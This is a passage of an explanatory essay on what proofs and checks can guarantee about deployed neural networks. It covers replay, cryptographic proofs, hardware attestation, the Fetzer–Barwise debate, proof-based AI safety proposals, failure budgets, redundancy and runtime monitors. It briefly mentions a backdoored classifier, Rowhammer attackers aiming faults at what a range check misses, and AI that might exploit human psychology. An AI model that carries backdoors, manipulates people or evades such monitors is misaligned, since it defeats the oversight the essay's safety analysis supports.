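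*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) reports a slowdown of under 7% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and almost none for a 70-billion-parameter one. But it notes that designers have given up some resistance to physical attacks to achieve such speeds, so the customer has to trust both the manufacturer and the cloud company that houses the machine.

Attestation does not check the arithmetic. A defective processor can sign a correct report about its software and then compute a wrong answer.

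| Method | What it establishes | What it assumes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bitwise replay | The recorded setup gives exactly the reported values | The checker has the weights and can reproduce every rounding step | Keeping records and rerunning a sample |
| Cryptographic proof | The committed integer model gives the reported output | The cryptography is secure and the proof software is correct | 41 to 50 times the computation in *Sable*, and some accuracy |
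| Hardware attestation | The machine started with the approved software | The manufacturer and the cloud company are trustworthy, and the processor works correctly | Up to about 7% more time |

### A faithful run of an unsafe model

All of these methods, including DiFR and TAO, provide evidence about which computation ran, but they don't show that the computation has the property the user wants. Szász and colleagues' digit classifier, for example, misclassifies almost every image when its backdoor is active. A replay would reproduce each wrong answer bit for bit, and a trusted processor would correctly report that it had loaded the approved software.

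*Certified but Private* (2026) uses cryptography to let a company prove that its quantised network has a stated guarantee without revealing the weights. The proof does not show that the company used that network to answer a particular request.

A user therefore needs both kinds of evidence, and both must refer to the same weights and arithmetic. The user cannot simply combine a robustness certificate for a bfloat16 model with a *Sable* proof, because *Sable* proves that the integer version ran.

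## What a proof about a deployed model can promise

A certificate is a theorem about a mathematical object, not about the physical chip, even if it models the chip's arithmetic to the last bit and there is good evidence that the chip loaded the certified weights. Philosophers and computer scientists argued about this difference in the late 1980s, when the proofs were about ordinary programs.

### The dispute over program proofs

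In 1969 the computer scientist C. A. R. Hoare wrote that people could in principle work out all the consequences of running a program from its text by deduction alone. The philosopher Fetzer (1988) disagreed in *Program verification*. He argued that a proof can settle what an algorithm does because an algorithm is a logical structure. But running a program on a computer involves physical causes, which people learn about only from experience, and experience never gives certainty. He concluded that verification could not guarantee a program's performance even in theory. The argument applies equally to neural networks, since a theorem about sums cannot rule out a defective transistor.

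In the letter *Editorial Process Verification*, Ardis, Basili and colleagues (1989) accused Fetzer of attacking a straw man, because verification researchers had already described the limits of their proofs in technical papers. In a printed reply, Fetzer named Hoare as someone who had made the claim they called a straw man. Fetzer also denied calling verification useless, arguing instead that nobody should pursue it in the false belief that it guarantees performance.

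The logician Jon Barwise tried to settle the matter. Barwise, in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (1989), treats a program proof as applied mathematics, which establishes a conditional:

if the machine behaves as the model describes, the program has the property.

A proof can show that a deployed network has a property if the network and its hardware match a mathematical model, but mathematics usually can't prove that they match. Engineers have to support that assumption with evidence, as physicists do when they apply a theorem about planetary orbits. Barwise uses the term "Fallacy of Identification" for confusing a mathematical model with the thing it describes.

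Barwise's own article shows how easily this happens. He quoted Hoare's sentence without the words "in any given environment", as the mathematician Richard Dudley later pointed out. Barwise replied that "environment" could mean either the physical machine or a mathematical description of it. The E in r(x; E) has the same double meaning. A verifier works with a description of E, while the customer's answers come from the hardware.

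### Testing the "if" part

*The Very Idea of Program Verification* (McCarthy, 1989) lists five ways a verified program can still go wrong. Each has a counterpart in neural networks.

| McCarthy's concern | Neural network example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| The machine fails | A defective processor miscalculates | Repeat the calculation on another processor |
| The manual misdescribes the machine | A matrix unit cuts off small terms | Run sums that give different results under different rounding rules |
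| The compiler makes a mistake | The compiled model drops the most likely token | Compare its output with a trusted reference |
| The proof checker has a bug | A solver's rounding error hides a counterexample | Check the proof with a simpler program |
| The specification is wrong | The proved property leaves out the harm | Review by people who know the intended use |

Passing these checks makes the assumptions more credible without proving them. *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer* (Paulson, 2025) compares a computer to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, a problem that a test drive would not reveal. Tests could miss the order detector's fault in the same way, because it misbehaves in only 5 of 10,302 orders of addition.

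Paulson thinks Fetzer's argument succeeds only against someone who would abandon all testing. The developers of seL4, a fully verified operating system kernel, still test code that is assumed correct in the proof, configurations that the proof doesn't cover, the kernel's speed, and whether its functions do what users expect. Engineers can therefore use a proof to decide where to concentrate their tests. When researchers tested CompCert, a largely verified C compiler, they found bugs in its unverified parts.

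### What advocates of proof-based AI safety assume about hardware

Some researchers want AI safety to rest largely on proofs. In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose that powerful chips should refuse to run any program that doesn't come with a proof of safety. They compare these restrictions to the laws of physics and say that violating the restrictions would be "provably physically impossible". They expect most of the programs to be ordinary code, because they consider neural networks too messy to verify. Ordinary code would avoid many of the problems of verifying a network, but it would run on the same fallible hardware.

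Some researchers argue that a computer has finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. This reasoning covers only the states and transitions in the mathematical description. A Rowhammer attack changes a bit through electrical leakage, which an ordinary description of a processor leaves out.

Tegmark and Omohundro are more cautious in their list of unsolved problems than in their main claim. The list includes bounding the error in describing a physical device as a computation, and proving that sensors would detect every physically possible attack. A device could erase its secret keys when it detects tampering, but they acknowledge that an attacker could exploit this response to disable the device. Stronger AI theorem provers make the necessary proofs easier to find, but they provide no evidence about how often a chip fails.

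*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guarantee more broadly. The guarantee requires a model of the world, a specification of acceptable effects, and a verifier that connects the two. It can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The world model can include a rate of hardware faults, so this approach can accommodate Fetzer's objection. If the model leaves out hardware faults, the guarantee applies only when none occur.

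In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) objects that nobody has such proofs for any physical system in use today. Dickson's main example is the Perseverance lander, which reached Mars in 2021. Engineers proved that its software was free of certain internal errors, but the proof did not cover a short circuit or a defective transistor in the lander's computer, let alone the success of the landing. By Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would lower the failure rate only from about 50% to 40%.

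Dickson also writes that advocates mostly expect to guarantee a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe replied that the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues requires quantifying the risk, which need not be zero. Dalrymple and colleagues' definition supports this reply, while Dickson's description fits Tegmark and Omohundro better. Another reply to Dickson points out that advocates also have narrower properties in mind, such as AI hardware that works only in permitted places or for a limited time.

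Dickson and Dalrymple and colleagues disagree less about hardware than they seem to. Dickson accepts that engineers can estimate failure rates but refuses to call an estimate a guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues accept probability bounds as guarantees, but a bound for a processor has to be based on measurements. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes a more radical objection from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, that a revision of physics could make a safety proof irrelevant. The paper gives no example of this, whereas defective processors already violate the assumptions of existing proofs.

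### Closing the implementation gap

Cordeiro and colleagues treat the mismatch between a verified network and its implementation as a problem for programming-language research. Their ideal is a single language for the network, its training and its specification, in which a number's type records the laws it obeys. If a specification relied on exact real numbers, the language would reject a floating-point implementation, because floating-point addition is not associative. The developer would need to write a specification that floating-point numbers can satisfy. Any outside library would also need a proof, or the language would have to generate equivalent code itself.

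They consider this too ambitious for the near future and suggest formal interfaces as a first step. Each tool in the chain would come with a precise statement of what it does and, ideally, a proof that a separate program can check. Current standards are far from this. The ONNX documentation, for example, describes convolution in one sentence, without a mathematical definition. None of the eight existing tools that Cordeiro and colleagues compare has all five features they want.

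The program around the network also affects what a proof guarantees. If an input can only be "no" or "yes", a developer may encode the answers as 0 and 1 and run the verifier on the whole range between them. The proof then has to cover inputs such as 0.97, which mean nothing in the application. Cordeiro and colleagues call this the embedding gap.

Manino and colleagues mention a number conversion error in conventional software that led to the loss of a rocket worth $370 million. They also cite a finding that software verifiers cannot prove two methods of matrix multiplication equivalent for arrays larger than 10 by 10 by 10, which is tiny for a neural network. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative to floating point.

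Fetzer's point would still hold even if this research succeeded completely. A type describes the arithmetic a chip is supposed to perform, and a flipped bit does not change the type. The research can reduce the "if" part of the guarantee to assumptions about the physical hardware, but an engineer still needs to know how often those assumptions fail.

### From a theorem to a failure budget

When a proof about a deployed model assumes a working processor, a runtime monitor is useful for detecting when that assumption fails. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* defends the approach of Dalrymple and colleagues against Dickson and other critics. A commenter on the post called runtime monitoring an excellent idea, but pointless for anyone who really has a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee.

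Safety engineers combine proofs, monitors and failure rates in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Geissler, Qutub and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, built part of one for image classifiers exposed to bit flips. For each type of fault they use the formula

probability of loss = probability of fault × [(1 − detection rate) + (1 − mitigation rate)].

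The formula multiplies the result by the severity of the harm and adds up all the fault types. It slightly overestimates the risk. If a monitor detects 99% of faults and the system then handles 95% of those, the bracketed term is 6%, while the exact chance that the protection fails is 5.95%.

To measure detection, Geissler and colleagues flipped single bits in the weights of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, choosing only sign and exponent bits. Without protection, 1.8% of tests turned a correct answer into a wrong one. A range check flagged almost all of these cases, missing a wrong answer in about 5 of every 100,000 tests. For faults that produce infinite or invalid values, they assume that the system can try again, switch to a backup or stop the vehicle. Their experiment measures what happens after a fault, so the fault rate has to come from another source.

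A budget sets the total probability of failure that the operator will accept. Suppose a verifier has proved that a controller never gives an unsafe command for any input in a region, and the proof allows for all the rounding on the deployed chip. Let q be the probability that a hardware fault causes an unsafe command in one query, and let N be the number of queries. Then

probability of at least one unsafe command ≤ N × q.

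If q is one in a billion and the system handles 100 million queries a year, the bound is a 10% chance per year. To meet an operator's limit of one in 1,000 per year, q must fall to one in 100 billion. An analog chip whose noise causes an unsafe command once in 10,000 runs would reach that limit in ten queries.

The bound also assumes that every input lies in the region. If one query in a million falls outside it, the controller handles 100 queries a year that the proof does not cover.

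Testing can support a value for q, but it takes a long time. To show with 95% confidence that q is below one in a billion, an engineer needs about 3 billion queries without a failure. At 1,000 queries a second, that takes 35 days. Showing that q is below one in 100 billion would take one machine more than nine years.

Redundancy is a cheaper way to meet the budget. Dalrymple and colleagues give the standard rule that if two redundant parts each fail with probability 1/n and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 1/n². Suppose a second processor repeats every query and the system stops if the answers differ. Both processors go wrong on the same query with probability 10^-18, so the probability of this happening in a year is at most 10^-10. The system would also stop unnecessarily about once every five years, provided that two healthy processors always return identical bits.

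### Shared causes and attackers

The bound N × q holds even if faults in different queries are correlated, because overlapping failures can only lower the total probability of failure. The rule for redundant processors, however, assumes that their faults are independent, which is false if both processors load the same corrupted weights or share a faulty power supply.

| Share of faults that affect both processors in the same way | Probability per query | Bound for 100 million queries |
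|---|---|---|
| None | 10^-18 | 10^-10 |
| 1% | 10^-11 | 0.001 |
| All | 10^-9 | 0.1 |

If just 1% of faults have a cause shared by both processors, the bound becomes ten million times larger and uses up the whole budget. Adding a third processor barely helps if the same causes would affect it too. Separate copies of the weights, separate power supplies and a different type of chip would help more, but with different chips, the comparison needs either bit-identical arithmetic or a tolerance.

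An average fault rate can also hide a defective machine. Suppose one processor in 1,000 gives an unsafe command once in a million queries and the others never do. The average is again one in a billion. An operator who sends all 100 million queries to one processor has a 99.9% chance of getting none and a 0.1% chance of getting about a hundred unsafe commands.

The measured rate q is almost irrelevant against an attacker, who can use Rowhammer to choose when to cause a fault and which data to target. The range check missed about 5 random faults in 100,000, but an attacker can look for exactly those faults. The operator therefore needs a separate argument that the attack is impossible or impractical, for example because no outsider can run programs on the same card.

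### Region proofs, test results and verified controls

Claims called "guarantees" depend on hardware in very different ways. A robustness certificate covers even untested inputs, but rounding, noise or a hardware fault can invalidate it.

A statistical test runs on the real machine, so its results already include the effects of ordinary rounding, but they do not cover rare events well. Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car completes a million miles without a failure, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. But a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing a million miles without one. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per million miles, the car needs about 3 million miles without a failure, and future traffic must resemble the traffic in the test.

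Engineers can also leave the network unverified and prove a property of simpler software around it. Suppose a small program limits the speed that a network requests for a vehicle. If the request is at most 50, the program passes it on, and otherwise it sends 50. The command then never exceeds 50, whatever the network computes.

Even this program needs care with floating point. A fault in the network can produce an invalid number, for which every comparison is false. The rule above then sends 50, which is safe. A program that replaces the request only if it is greater than 50 would send the invalid number to the vehicle, even though it looks equivalent.

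| Hardware departure | Proof over an input region | Test results | Proof about a separate speed limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding or a new order of addition | Needs enough margin or a verifier that covers it | Covered if the tests used the same settings | Still holds |
| Quantised copy of the network | Needs a new proof or a bound on the change | Needs new tests | Still holds |
| Analog noise in the network | Holds only with some probability | Covered for the tested chip and conditions | Still holds |
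| Fault in the network's processor | May fail | Usually too rare to appear | Still holds |
| Fault in the limiter's processor | Not affected | Usually too rare to appear | May fail |

The limiter is small enough that an operator can run copies of it on several separate processors. Its guarantee is also narrow, since a speed below 50 may still be dangerous near a crossing. For a language model, similar software can block forbidden commands, but it can't determine whether a paragraph of advice is honest. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds welcomes verified software as a tool but not as a substitute for work on AI safety.

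### When the specification omits the harm

Perfect hardware would not help if the proof covered the wrong property. McCarthy illustrates this with a program that controls airport landings. One specification concerns only the program's inputs and outputs. For example, it may require the program to clear an aircraft to land only after the previous one has left the runway. An engineer can prove that the program meets this specification from its text and the rules of the programming language.

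Another specification is that the aircraft land safely. This also depends on the sensors and radio working, the pilots obeying instructions, and every aircraft using the system. An engineer can prove it only within a theory of how all of these behave. Barwise considers such a theory much harder to get right than a model of the computer, and notes that many bugs in released software come from situations the designers failed to anticipate.

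A valid proof that a program meets its specification can be worthless to the user, because the specification may require nothing. Ladkin (2019), in the mailing-list post *Fetzer*, points out that if a specification is logically true, a one-step proof shows that any real program meets it. Ladkin uses this example to refute the claim that program verification is impossible.

For advanced AI, the harm may be hard to define. Ammann wants to use the approach for systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter asks how anyone would write a specification that forbids such exploitation.

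Robustness certificates have the same weakness on a smaller scale, because they guarantee only that the network's answer stays the same. If a network mistakes an image of a stop sign for a speed limit sign, a valid certificate for that image guarantees that the network makes the same mistake on every image in the certified region around it.
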